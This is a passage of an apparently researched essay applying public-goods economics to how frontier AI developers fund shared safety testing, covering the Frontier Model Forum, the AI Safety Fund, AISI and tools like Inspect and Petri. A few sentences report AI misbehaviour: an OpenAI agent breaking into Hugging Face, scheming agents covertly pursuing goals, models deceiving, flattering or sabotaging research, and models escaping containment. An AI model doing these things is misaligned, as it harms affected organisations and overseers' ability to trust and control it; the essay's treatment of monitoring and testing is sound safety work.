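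With so few countries, one country can change the result. Leaving the United States out of the 1964 figures lowers the correlation to about 0.36, which could easily be chance, while leaving out Portugal instead raises it to about 0.73. Portugal had the second-smallest economy and the second-highest defence percentage. Olson and Zeckhauser cite its fight against Angola's independence movement as an example of military spending for a purely national purpose. The United States also had its own reasons to keep large forces, so its 9.0 percent wasn't all a contribution to the alliance.

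A second comparison within NATO is more useful for anyone designing a fund. The allies shared the cost of common pipelines and supply depots by negotiated percentages, so each paid a fixed part of every addition. Smaller allies tended to spend a larger percentage of their national income on these facilities than larger allies did, reversing the earlier pattern, with a correlation of −0.54. The theory predicts that such cost sharing removes the disproportionate burden on the largest member, because no ally pays the full price of expanding the common good. But the facilities were in continental Europe and eventually became the property of the host countries, most of which were smaller allies, so it is unclear how much of the reversal came from the sharing rule and how much from these private benefits.

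In the six-developer example, a matching rule would charge each developer a share of the bill equal to its share of the benefit. Developer 1 would pay $3.6 million and Developer 6 would pay $0.96 million. All six would also agree on how many tests to build, because their shares of the cost and the benefit would match. But someone has to find out each developer's share of the benefit, and a developer whose bill depends on its answer has an incentive to send the false signals Samuelson described.

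Olson and Zeckhauser also concluded that allies who distrust one another may contribute more in total, because each also wants forces for its own purposes. A developer might likewise pay for a shared cybersecurity test mainly to find the holes in its own model. Its competitors would benefit even if it didn't care about them.

### Does a larger group provide less?

Olson claimed that as a group grows, it falls further short of the best amount of a shared good and also provides less of it in total. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that the second claim is true of goods that run out as more members share them, but not in general. When a good doesn't run out, the total normally rises with group size, because existing members cut back by less than a new member contributes.

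As a group grows, its members can provide more in total yet fall further short of the best amount. Suppose developers lend staff to a common testing team, each tester is worth 4 to every developer, and a developer that lends *n* testers loses work worth *n*². The loss rises faster than the number of testers because the first was idle anyway, while later ones have to leave urgent work. Each developer lends two testers, because a third would add 5 to its loss and bring it a benefit of only 4. Two developers therefore lend 4 testers in total, and six lend 12. If each developer counted the benefit to all, two would lend 8 and six would lend 72. The larger group supplies three times as many testers as the smaller one, but only a sixth of its best amount, compared with half for the smaller group.

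Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), studied groups that compete with each other for a prize, such as lobbies seeking different policies from one government. A group's chance of winning is its share of everybody's total effort. Each winner receives

w = λP + (1 − λ)M/N,

where P is the part of the prize that every member of the winning group enjoys in full, M is the part that its N members divide, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how public the prize is. What matters is how quickly the cost of extra effort rises. If a member's total cost rises at least as steeply as the square of its effort, larger groups win more often even when the members have to divide the whole prize. Many people doing a little each can beat a few people doing a lot. With less steeply rising costs, larger groups still win more often if the prize is public enough. Olson's result is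 certain for groups of every size only if each extra unit of effort costs the same and the prize is wholly private. Even where larger groups win more often, though, their members do worse individually if they have to divide the whole prize.

This result doesn't carry over directly to shared testing, which isn't a contest between rival groups of developers, but I think the difference between giving money and giving time does. Esteban and Ray note that for anyone who can borrow freely, each extra dollar costs about the same as the last, whereas each extra hour is harder to give. A rich developer can easily add a million dollars to a fund, but it has a limited number of people who can test a model for biological risk. Bringing in more developers should therefore help more with staff than with money.

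Oliver and Marwell made the most direct objection to Olson in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988). They asked whether the cost of a good rises with the number of people who use it. The cost of a bridge doesn't, and neither does the cost of writing a test that anybody can download. If such a test is worth 10 to each developer, it is worth 60 in total to six developers and 600 to sixty. Each developer's fraction F becomes ten times smaller, but so does the threshold C/V. The developer still compares its own 10 with the cost of 12, and the other users don't affect its decision. Olson had considered a case like this and dismissed it as having no practical importance, which was more reasonable in 1965 than it is for software.

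Oliver and Marwell accepted Olson's argument for goods whose costs rise with the number of users. Testers' time is an example, since each additional developer brings another model that takes weeks to test. The group-size problem should therefore be worse for a shared testing team than for a published set of questions.

They also showed that a larger group may need fewer contributors. Their example is a $125 software package for the users of a shared computer, who would each give $5 on average. If everyone would give $5, buying the package takes 25 people, whatever the size of the group. If some would give much more than others, a group of 100 would need about 15 contributors, a group of 1,000 about 9, and a group of 10,000 only 7, because larger groups contain more unusually generous or interested people. This works only if these contributors can find each other and act together.

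By this reasoning, a group of six developers is less likely than a larger group to include one big contributor. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being willing to pay alone, the chance that at least one of the six is willing is 47 percent. With twenty developers it would be 88 percent. But Diekmann's game suggests that having more willing payers also leads to more waiting. Oliver and Marwell acknowledge this, but reply that somebody nearly always phones the electricity company during a power cut. Both arguments can be right, because a phone call takes little effort compared with the benefit of having the power back. In Diekmann's formula, if the cost of volunteering is 1 percent of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is at most 1 percent, even in a huge group. The developers' problem is serious only when the cost of a test is a large fraction of its value to the developer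 paying for it.

Experiments also give reason to doubt that small groups do better. Walker and Williams found that groups of 40 and 100 people provided a public good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10.

Olson also assumes that members look after their own interests, which may fit some frontier developers badly, since several say that they aim to benefit humanity as well as make money. Suppose the test is also worth $600 million to the public, and each of six equal developers counts 1 percent of that as its own gain. Each then values the test at $16 million instead of $10 million, so any of them would pay the $12 million cost alone rather than go without the test, which none would have done before. But a developer that cares only about whether the test exists will be just as happy if a competitor pays, so the six may wait for each other. The waiting stops only if a developer also wants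 to be the one that pays, perhaps out of duty or for the credit.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the developers outside it

The FMF is the nearest thing frontier developers have to the organisation in Olson's theory. Its executive director told a congressional subcommittee in June that it had six members (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). This is small even for a trade association. Olson cited figures for 421 associations in the metal products industry, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. He argued that businesses organise much more easily than consumers because most industries contain few firms.

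The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three requirements for members: the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and "clear intentions to contribute". Only the last addresses free riding. As published, it doesn't specify how much a member must contribute, so a company can meet it and still give less than it would under a binding rule.

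Six companies with one board seat each can easily see who attends meetings and who pays, but they can't easily tell whether a member has found a new way past a model's safeguards and kept quiet about it. Olson distinguished small groups from large ones by whether members notice what others contribute. By that standard, the FMF may behave like a small group when raising money and more like a large one when sharing findings.

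The existence of the FMF is consistent with Olson's argument. Its operating revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year is small for its member companies, and one of them could plausibly gain enough from its work to cover that alone. That would make the members what Olson calls a privileged group, which should manage to provide something this cheap. A harder and better test of the theory is whether the members would jointly pay for safety testing that costs many times more.

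In June 2026 the FMF's members didn't include xAI or any Chinese company, including DeepSeek. A developer outside the FMF can still contribute. xAI's testing agreement with CAISI, for example, may benefit the public more than FMF membership would. A company may also be outside because it can't show the required safety record. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. Export control law could make it hard to admit a Chinese developer even if one applied.

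Companies outside the FMF can free ride on its published reports, which explain how to assess dangerous capabilities, set risk thresholds and use third-party assessors. The six members also share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities through a private channel, under a voluntary agreement that all of them have signed. Outsiders can't use this channel, which gives them a reason to join.

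Meserole also described outsiders who train a model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, a form of distillation. Others have accused several companies of this, including DeepSeek. The copying company free rides on the original developer's capability research but not on its safety work, because the copied model gets the abilities without the safeguards. This makes everybody less safe, including the original developer, and a higher contribution to a common testing fund would do little to prevent it.

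It is hard to find out what each member gives. The annual report gives a single revenue figure for the whole organisation. It names the four founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as supporters of its AI Safety Fund, alongside several philanthropic donors, but doesn't say how much any of them gave. The other two members, Amazon and Meta, aren't listed, but this doesn't show that they are free riders, since they may have given staff, findings or membership fees instead.

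The missing figures also make it impossible to repeat the NATO test on the FMF. Even with those figures, there would be only six members to compare, so a rank correlation between size and contribution would have to reach about 0.83 to be significant by the standard Olson and Zeckhauser used. The meaning of size would also be open to dispute, because in Olson's theory the "largest" member is the one with the most to gain from the good, which needn't be the company with the most revenue. Google is much larger than Anthropic, but a collapse of trust in AI would threaten nearly all of Anthropic's business and only part of Google's.

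### Shared tests and a shared pause

The philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the free-rider problem to AI in an article for The Conversation in 2023. Thousands of researchers and technology leaders had just signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Juvshik argued that companies that paused would make a sacrifice, while those that carried on would get ahead and still benefit from safer AI. He thought governments would need enforceable rules, backed by heavy fines or even the power to shut down experiments, because good intentions wouldn't be enough. The rules would have to be international, as with climate change.

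Reduced risk is a better candidate for a public good than AI itself, which Juvshik calls a public good and compares to a subway system. A developer can refuse to serve anyone who doesn't pay, much as a subway can put in ticket barriers. Juvshik also treats overtaking a paused competitor as free riding, but most of that gain comes from winning the race. If one company pauses and the rest carry on, there may be very little extra safety for anyone to benefit from.

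Juvshik writes that regulation is often the only alternative when trust and goodwill can't prevent free riding, but doesn't ask whether half a dozen companies might differ from a whole population. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville 2021), which summarises a review by de Neufville and Seth Baum, also considers private markets and self-organisation by the community. De Neufville and Baum think none of the three approaches solves every collective action problem. They add that private and common interests are usually easiest to align for club goods, which include tests with restricted access but not a pause in development.

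Juvshik's argument about enforcement is stronger, at least for a pause. Olson distinguished between groups that gain from having more members and groups in which whatever one member takes, the others lose. Companies that agree to keep prices high are the second kind. A single company outside the agreement can take their customers, so they need nearly everyone to take part, and that gives each company a reason to hold out for better terms. A pause has much the same weakness, because a developer that keeps training can take business from those that stopped. Shared tests don't need everyone to take part. If the six members of the FMF build a good test for biological risk, they will still have it even if xAI and DeepSeek contribute nothing.

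## How much a voluntary common fund raises

Each developer that joins shared testing still has to decide how much to give. Economists have a standard model of that decision, which predicts how large a voluntary fund will be. Its prediction of what happens when a government adds money is rather discouraging.

### Where the gifts stop

Suppose n identical firms can pay into a fund for shared tests. Let G be the total in the fund and gᵢ firm i's own gift. Each firm values the tests at a·ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm and a measures how much the firm cares about shared tests. Firm i's net gain is therefore

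a·ln(G) − gᵢ.

With this formula, one more dollar in the fund is worth a/G dollars to each firm, so each added dollar is worth less as the fund grows. The formula can't describe an empty fund, because ln(0) is minus infinity, but it works for comparing funds with some money in them.

A firm gives another dollar as long as a/G is more than 1. Giving therefore stops when a/G = 1, which makes the voluntary fund

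G = a.

Samuelson's condition adds up the benefit to all n firms. The efficient fund is the one at which n·a/G = 1, or

G = n·a.

So six firms raise a sixth of the efficient amount. If a is $12 million, they raise $12 million when $72 million would be best. Suppose each gives $2 million. If a rule made each give $12 million instead, each firm would pay $10 million more and get tests worth another $21.5 million to it (12 × ln 6), leaving it $11.5 million better off.

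Sixty firms would still raise only $12 million. When developers lent testers in the earlier example, a larger group provided more in total because each extra tester cost a developer more than the last. Here each extra dollar costs a firm the same however much it has already given, so a new firm's contribution only replaces money that other firms would have given.

The calculation gives the total but not each firm's share. Six gifts of $2 million and a single gift of $12 million are both equilibria. If the firms value the tests differently, the one with the highest a pays for everything. Suppose one firm has an a of 12 and the other five have 8. The first firm gives until the fund reaches $12 million. At that point another dollar in the fund is worth 67 cents to each of the other five, so they give nothing. This is an extreme version of what Olson called the exploitation of the great by the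 small.

The fraction of one sixth follows from assuming that the value of the tests rises with the logarithm of G. If it rose with the square root of G instead, six firms would raise only a thirty-sixth of the efficient amount. If a few tests provided nearly all the value, the firms would raise most of the efficient amount. In general the firms raise too little, but the size of the shortfall depends on how the value of the tests rises with G, which nobody has measured.

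### Why moving money between givers may change nothing

The firms in this example give the same amount whether they are rich or poor, but most donors give more when they have more. Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good*, found that moving income from one such donor to another doesn't change the total the group gives.

Suppose two foundations each have $90 million. Each foundation's satisfaction is ln(x) + ln(G), where x is the money it keeps for other work and G is the total in the shared fund. Giving another dollar raises its satisfaction by 1/G through the fund and lowers it by 1/x, so each foundation gives until x equals G. Each gives $30 million and keeps $60 million, and the fund holds $60 million. The efficient fund would hold $90 million.

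If $20 million moves from one foundation to the other, they have $110 million and $70 million. The richer one then gives $50 million and the poorer one gives $10 million, so the fund still holds $60 million and each foundation still keeps $60 million. Warr showed that this holds even if the donors have different tastes, as long as everyone affected was already giving and no donor loses more than it gave.

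Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) showed in *On the private provision of public goods* that transfers beyond that limit change who gives, and therefore the size of the fund. If the foundations have $130 million and $50 million, the poorer one gives nothing and the richer one gives $65 million. Dividing the money equally again would shrink the fund to $60 million. In their *Guest editor's introduction* to an issue marking the paper's twentieth anniversary, Andreoni and Kanbur (2007) count among its surprises that more equal incomes can reduce the amount of the public good.

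### When public money displaces private money

The same reasoning applies to taxes. Suppose a government takes $10 million from each of the two equal foundations and puts the $20 million into the fund. Each foundation cuts its gift from $30 million to $20 million, and the fund stays at $60 million. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of work on the model, call this dollar-for-dollar crowding out. The University of Pisa's *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017) points out that the government can enlarge the fund only by driving private gifts to zero. If it took $40 million from each foundation, the fund would hold $80 million and neither foundation would add anything.

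In the six-firm example, even a government grant that costs the firms nothing reduces their gifts dollar for dollar. Each firm considers only the fund's total and stops giving once it reaches *a*, which is $12 million here. A $5 million grant cuts gifts from $12 million to $7 million. A $12 million grant ends them, and only grant money beyond that increases the fund.

Crowding out is weaker when some donors give nothing. In the example of the foundations with $130 million and $50 million, if the government takes $10 million from the poorer one for the fund, that foundation has no gift to cut. The richer one cuts its gift by only $5 million, because it treats the new money partly as an addition to its own wealth and spends some of the gain on its other work. The fund grows from $65 million to $70 million. This exception applies only when donors' giving depends on their wealth. In the six-firm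 example, a firm that gives would cut its gift by the full amount regardless of whom the government taxed.

The more important exception for companies is that giving may bring its own reward. In *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, Andreoni (1990) assumed that donors care about their own gift as well as the total, and found that crowding out is then incomplete. He had charities in mind, where the reward might be a "warm glow" or relief from social pressure. A company might get good publicity or a say in what the fund pays for.

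To add this to the example, suppose each firm also gains ln(gᵢ) million dollars from its own gift. Each firm now gives until 12/G + 1/gᵢ = 1. The table compares the two versions, in millions of dollars.

| Government grant | Gifts without own reward | Total fund | Gifts with own reward | Total fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | 15 | 20 |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
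| 20 | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

With the reward, a $5 million government grant reduces firms' giving by $3 million, so the fund grows by $2 million. Firms also keep giving after the government has paid more than they would have raised without the reward. So if companies keep giving to something a government already funds generously, they probably care about more than the total, or their money buys something the government's doesn't.

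### The AI Safety Fund

The nearest real example is the AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023. It raised $12 million, according to the annual report of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), from the FMF's four founding members and four philanthropic funders: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. Amazon and Meta weren't among the first supporters because they didn't join the FMF until May 2024, but that doesn't explain why they haven't contributed to the fund since.

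The AI Safety Fund's first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients for biosafety tests, methods of dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to detect deceptive behaviour by AI. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would support only research on models already deployed. It could pay someone to write a test that developers later ran before a release, but it did not pay outsiders to examine an unreleased model.

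A second round gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* says that reviewers chose them from over 100 proposals. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that look for scheming, in which AI agents covertly pursue goals their users don't share. SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that might enable large-scale harm, and the University of Illinois is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer. The fund asked for proposals in late 2024 and made the awards in November 2025.

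The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test. The FMF counts 322 questions in it, more than the 279 in the Beam report, and says that safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can now use it. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights for about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* described that benchmark as complete in June 2025, but according to the annual report later that year, its release was still waiting for a review of whether it was too dangerous to share. The two tests are therefore closer to club goods than to the freely available good in the model, though the FMF does not describe payment as a condition for using the virology test.

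The two tests are a respectable result for $12 million. Both required scarce expertise, which a developer would also have had to find to write its own version.

The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, ran the fund at first. The FMF took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. So the developers' own association now chooses who gets grants to study their models, which is a weaker arrangement even if the choices turn out the same.

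The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million, so at most $2.8 million of the $12 million remains, before subtracting the cost of running the fund. In a letter in the annual report, the executive director says the fund had allocated more than $10 million, which would leave less than $2 million. The FMF plans to spend the remainder on "narrowly-scoped research projects that target urgent bottlenecks". In August 2026, its *AI Safety Fund* page still listed only two rounds and the same eight supporters as in April 2024. The developers don't appear to have refilled the fund.

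### The FMF's own income

The FMF's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. This money is separate from the original AI Safety Fund. The FMF's tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, available on Siviq, a website that reproduces the filings of American non-profits, shows $2,000,000 in membership dues, about $1 million in spending, and no grants. The spending included $202,278 on legal fees and $165,105 on advertising.

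A total of $2 million from four founders is $500,000 each, and $3 million from six members is the same. That looks like a flat fee, although the FMF hasn't published one and the match could be a coincidence. If it is a flat fee, the voluntary-gift model doesn't describe it well. A member can't pay less when another company joins, and a company that stops paying presumably loses its board seat and its access to the private channel for findings. The FMF can collect dues reliably because it can exclude companies that don't pay, whereas the AI Safety Fund depended on gifts and has shrunk.

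### Small compared with what?

The fund is small compared with some of what its supporters spend elsewhere. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyberdefence for essential American services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). That is more than 80 times the AI Safety Fund, though it includes AI tools, training and technical help as well as any cash. OpenAI also chose the purpose and gets the credit, and it made the commitment while facing criticism because its agent had broken into Hugging Face.

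A single philanthropic funder can also outspend the joint fund. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, is funded by a $36 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving. That is three times what four developers and four philanthropic funders together put into the joint fund.

Government funding varies widely. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the UK's AISI had £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, while its American counterpart, CAISI, would receive about $10 million for the year. The British figure isn't an annual budget, but that alone can't explain so large a gap. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government promised AISI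 another £120 million in October.

AISI's Alignment Project is the closest public equivalent to the developers' fund. It pays for research on making AI systems do what people intend, rather than for testing, but both produce similar shared knowledge. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, philanthropists and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. By February 2026 it had £27 million for 60 projects, with OpenAI contributing £5.6 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's contribution, about $7.5 million, is more than half the size of the AI Safety Fund. The announcement doesn't say how much Anthropic, Amazon or Microsoft gave.

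These comparisons show that the developers could afford a much larger joint fund, but not that one would be worth the money. The model predicts a small fund when firms wait for each other to pay, but the fund would also be small if developers got more from testing in-house. A developer's own staff can work on models it hasn't released, which the AI Safety Fund would not pay outsiders to do. They can also start next week instead of waiting a year for a grant, and keep embarrassing or commercially useful findings private. A company that prefers in-house testing for these reasons might not want a bigger common fund even if a rule made all its competitors pay too, in which case it wouldn't be free riding.

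A shortage of good projects could also keep a fund small, but the number of applications makes that less likely. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications, invited 101 full proposals and funded 60. Some of the other 41 were presumably not good enough, and some of the winners may have been marginal, but some worthwhile projects probably went unfunded for lack of money. The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in the announcement that another round would open in the summer. Its page *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, but that AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

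The size of the existing fund doesn't show which explanation is right, because the developers could collectively want a fund of $12 million or one six times as large. Matching schemes are one way to find out.

### Has public money displaced developers' money?

The simplest version of the model would predict very little corporate giving in Britain by 2026 if public and private money bought the same thing, because the government had already put in far more than the AI Safety Fund ever raised. Yet OpenAI gave its £5.6 million to a project that AISI had set up and other funders were already supporting.

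OpenAI's stated reasons for giving are more consistent with AISI's fund attracting its money than displacing it. In a statement quoted by Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI said that "our funding does not create a new program or selection process" and that the grant would increase the number of vetted projects the existing process could support. AISI had already paid to set up a fund and find reviewers, so OpenAI's money could go further than it would have in a new fund. OpenAI's Mia Glaese told Computer Weekly, in *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*, that the grant "complements our internal alignment work". A company would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, but it makes sense if outside researchers try approaches that OpenAI's own teams wouldn't.

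The new AI Biosecurity Lab is a clearer case of each side supplying something the other lacks. The British government is paying £100 million for it. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI is giving £100 million in computing and model credits, plus access to its models, and that Anthropic is giving up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. None of the companies' share is cash. The government's money makes their contribution more valuable because it pays for an institution that can use the credits, whereas in the six-firm example a government dollar exactly replaces a company dollar.

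The £200 million probably overstates what the companies are giving up. Credits valued at list price cost a developer much less than their face value if its computers would otherwise stand idle, but may cost close to face value if paying customers are waiting for them. Credits also get the lab's researchers used to working with the donor's models, the kind of private reward that keeps companies giving in Andreoni's version of the model. Nvidia, which sells chips, had the same incentive to pledge $250 million of computing power to British safety research earlier in October.

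There is some evidence that public spending may displace developers' contributions. The developers' own fund has dwindled while public spending has grown, but the fund also lost its manager, and its founders may have meant to pay only once. OpenAI might also have given its $7.5 million to the AI Safety Fund if the Alignment Project hadn't existed. In that case, the British project would have diverted money from another shared fund without raising the total.

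To tell these apart, researchers would need each company's total spending on outside safety work before and after a government unexpectedly raised or cut its own spending, but companies don't publish that total. Philanthropic money is even harder to separate from developers' money because, according to Stan, the next wave of safety grants depends on AI companies' stock market listings. If the listings go well, developers and philanthropists will both have more to give, and their contributions could rise together even if each philanthropic dollar displaced part of a developer's.

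## When the weakest or the best contribution decides the result

The standard model of voluntary giving adds contributions together. This makes sense for money, since a dollar from Google does as much for a common fund as a dollar from Anthropic. Other contributions don't add up like this. If six developers each write the same testing software, they have little more than if one had written it. And if five developers keep their most dangerous models securely contained, the sixth can still let one of its own escape.

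### Sum, minimum and maximum

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares three rules for combining separate contributions into a shared good. Under the usual sum rule, everybody gets the total. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, everybody gets the largest, as when several laboratories look for a cure and patients use the best one.

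Suppose three developers put in efforts of 9, 9 and 4.

| Who adds one unit | Sum | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22 | 4 | 9 |
| A developer at 9 | 23 | 4 | 10 |
| The developer at 4 | 23 | 5 | 9 |

Under the sum rule, it doesn't matter who adds the unit. Under the weakest-link rule, only the weak developer's unit helps. Under the best-shot rule, a strong developer's unit helps only if it puts that developer's contribution above everyone else's, as it does here.

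The temptation to free ride also differs between the rules. Under the sum rule, a developer that cuts its effort by one unit saves the full cost of that unit and loses only its own share of the benefit. The best-shot rule creates a stronger temptation, because one of the two developers at 9 could stop work entirely and the maximum would still be 9. The risk is that both stop, each expecting the other to continue, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Under the weakest-link rule, the developer at 4 can't rely on the others at all, because if it drops to 3, the result also drops to 3. The developers at 9 could drop to 4 without harming anyone, because their last five units don't improve the result.

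Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and worse under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reported the same ranking in experiments. But underprovision is measured against what the group would choose together, so even when it is mild, a group with one member that finds safety very expensive may still end up with very little of it.

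### Who works and who rides

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer systems whose reliability depends on several people's work. Each party's expected gain is

P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ,

where xᵢ is party i's effort, cᵢ is what each unit of effort costs it, and vᵢ is what a working system is worth to it. F is the sum, minimum or maximum of the efforts, and P(F) is the probability that the system works. More effort raises P, but by less each time.

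Suppose effort F succeeds with probability P(F) = F/(1 + F), so one unit gives a 50 percent chance of success and three units give 75 percent. Developer A values success at $16 million and developer B at $9 million, and a unit of effort costs either of them $1 million. A developer working alone adds effort until vᵢ/(1 + F)² = 1, so A stops at 3 units and B at 2.

| Rule | A's effort | B's effort | Chance of success | Chance if they maximised their joint gain |
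|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 | 0 | 75% | 80% |
| Best shot, A works | 3 | 0 | 75% | 80% |
| Best shot, B works | 0 | 2 | 67% | 80% |
| Weakest link | 2 | 2 | 67% | 72% |

Under the sum rule, A does all the work, just as the keenest firm paid for the whole voluntary fund. In Varian's model, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does the work, so a low cost matters as much as a high benefit.

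Varian treated the best-shot case as equivalent to the sum case, but with these numbers the best-shot case has an additional equilibrium, in which B works and A free rides. If B supplies 2 units, A gets $10.7 million by doing nothing. Under the sum rule, A would add one unit to B's two and get $11 million. Under the best-shot rule, A would have to supply all three units itself and would get only $9 million. Both developers can therefore end up relying on the work of the one that cares less.

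Under the weakest-link rule, A would like 3 units, but anything it supplies beyond B's 2 is wasted. There are many equilibria, and the best is for both to supply 2. If each expects the other to supply 1, each supplies 1, and they can even get stuck at zero. They need some assurance about what the other will supply. If one moves first and the other can see how much it supplied, both supply 2.

Moving first can do harm under the sum rule. If A can commit to supplying nothing, B will supply 2 units, and A will get $10.7 million instead of the $9 million it gets by supplying 3. The chance of success then falls from 75 to 67 percent. So a developer helps by announcing early how carefully it will contain its models, but an early announcement about a common fund may just be a way of making others pay.

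A strong developer can also gain by paying a weak one to do more. In the weakest-link example, raising both efforts from 2 to about 2.5 would leave A about $270,000 better off and B about $80,000 worse off. If A paid B $100,000 to agree, both would benefit.

If some developers need more resources than others to do the same work, adding developers raises reliability under the sum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who can do the work with few resources. Reliability falls under the weakest-link rule, since the group is also more likely to include somebody who needs many resources to take the same care. For example, a new AI company might write a better test than any competitor, but it might also be the one that fails to contain its model.

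### What fines and liability can do

Under the sum rule, a regulator could make A supply the efficient 4 units by fining it $9 million, the amount B loses, whenever the system fails. A failure would then cost A $25 million, which equals the two developers' combined loss before the fine. Varian's general rule is to fine whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, and to set the fine at the amount that failure costs the others.

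The money could also go to B as compensation. Lawyers call this strict liability, meaning that A pays however careful it was. B then has no reason to prevent a failure, so it does nothing. Under the sum rule this does no harm, because B had no work to do in the efficient plan.

Under the weakest-link rule, nothing A did could make up for B's idleness. Varian therefore recommends a negligence rule. A court sets a standard of care, here about 2.5 units each, and a party that falls short pays the other's losses if the system fails. As long as one party meets the standard, the other gains nothing by doing less. But the court has to know what the standard should be, which is hard when the technology changes every few months.

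### When another firm's lapse can ruin yours

In Varian's weakest-link case, one developer's care is useless without the other's. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies a less extreme case, in which a firm can protect itself from its own mistakes but not from everyone else's. Its main example is airline baggage. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 entered the baggage system in Malta, and nobody inspected the bag when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

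Suppose an unprotected firm has a 20 percent chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000, and an unprotected partner has a 10 percent chance of passing such a loss on to it. Protection costs 185 and removes only the risk that originates within the firm. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

| | Other firm protects itself | Other firm doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects itself** | 185 | 285 |
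| **Firm doesn't** | 200 | 280 |

The firm should protect itself if the other firm does, and not otherwise. Protection is worth less when the other firm is unprotected, because the other firm may ruin it anyway and a firm can only be ruined once. The outcome is stable if both firms protect themselves or if neither does, although each would save 95 if both did. Both outcomes are stable whenever protection costs between 180 and 200. Below 180, each firm protects itself whatever the other does, and above 200, neither does.

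With ten airlines, the lower limit is still 180.9, barely changed, because a dangerous bag can end up on only one other plane. In a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the rest. With the same probabilities and ten machines, the lower limit is about 77 under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, and it approaches zero as the network grows. An AI model that escapes from a test is more like a computer virus than a bag, since it can attack several companies.

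In this example, a firm whose partner was protected would be willing to spend up to 300 on protection, instead of 200, if it had to pay for the damage it passed on. But somebody would have to prove where the damage came from, and the Lockerbie investigators needed months to trace one bag. An industry association could avoid that problem by requiring its members to refuse business from unprotected firms, as airlines could refuse transferred bags from carriers that don't screen them. Similarly, the makers of dangerous AI tests could supply them only to developers that show they can contain a model.

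### Tools that one body builds and many use

Testing software is close to a best-shot good. After UK AISI published its testing framework, Inspect, in May 2024, others could stop building their own. AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its in-house framework after a three-month trial, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect and contributes code to it. Government bodies elsewhere also use Inspect. In June 2026 AISI published a guide to the equipment and working methods around the software. AISI says every serious testing team had been developing this equipment and these methods from scratch.

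Anthropic developed Petri through its fellowship programme and released it in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model plays out scenarios that might lead the tested model to deceive or flatter a user, or to help with something harmful. Another model then grades the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri on every new Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

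In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that other companies would trust Petri's results as neutral. A company may well hesitate to rely on a test that a competitor can rewrite. JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, is a founder of Meridian Labs, and Anthropic describes Inspect as one of the non-profit's tools. UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), the record for the 26 September release, still lists the institute as the author, so the two organisations appear to share the work.

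Using these tools without contributing does little direct harm, since they are non-rival. A competitor that runs Petri but contributes no code may not be free riding, because a sensible binding rule wouldn't require it to build a second Petri, though the rule might require it to help pay for the first. Users can also help without meaning to. An AISI engineer said that bug reports from users of a related library had guided the development of Inspect.

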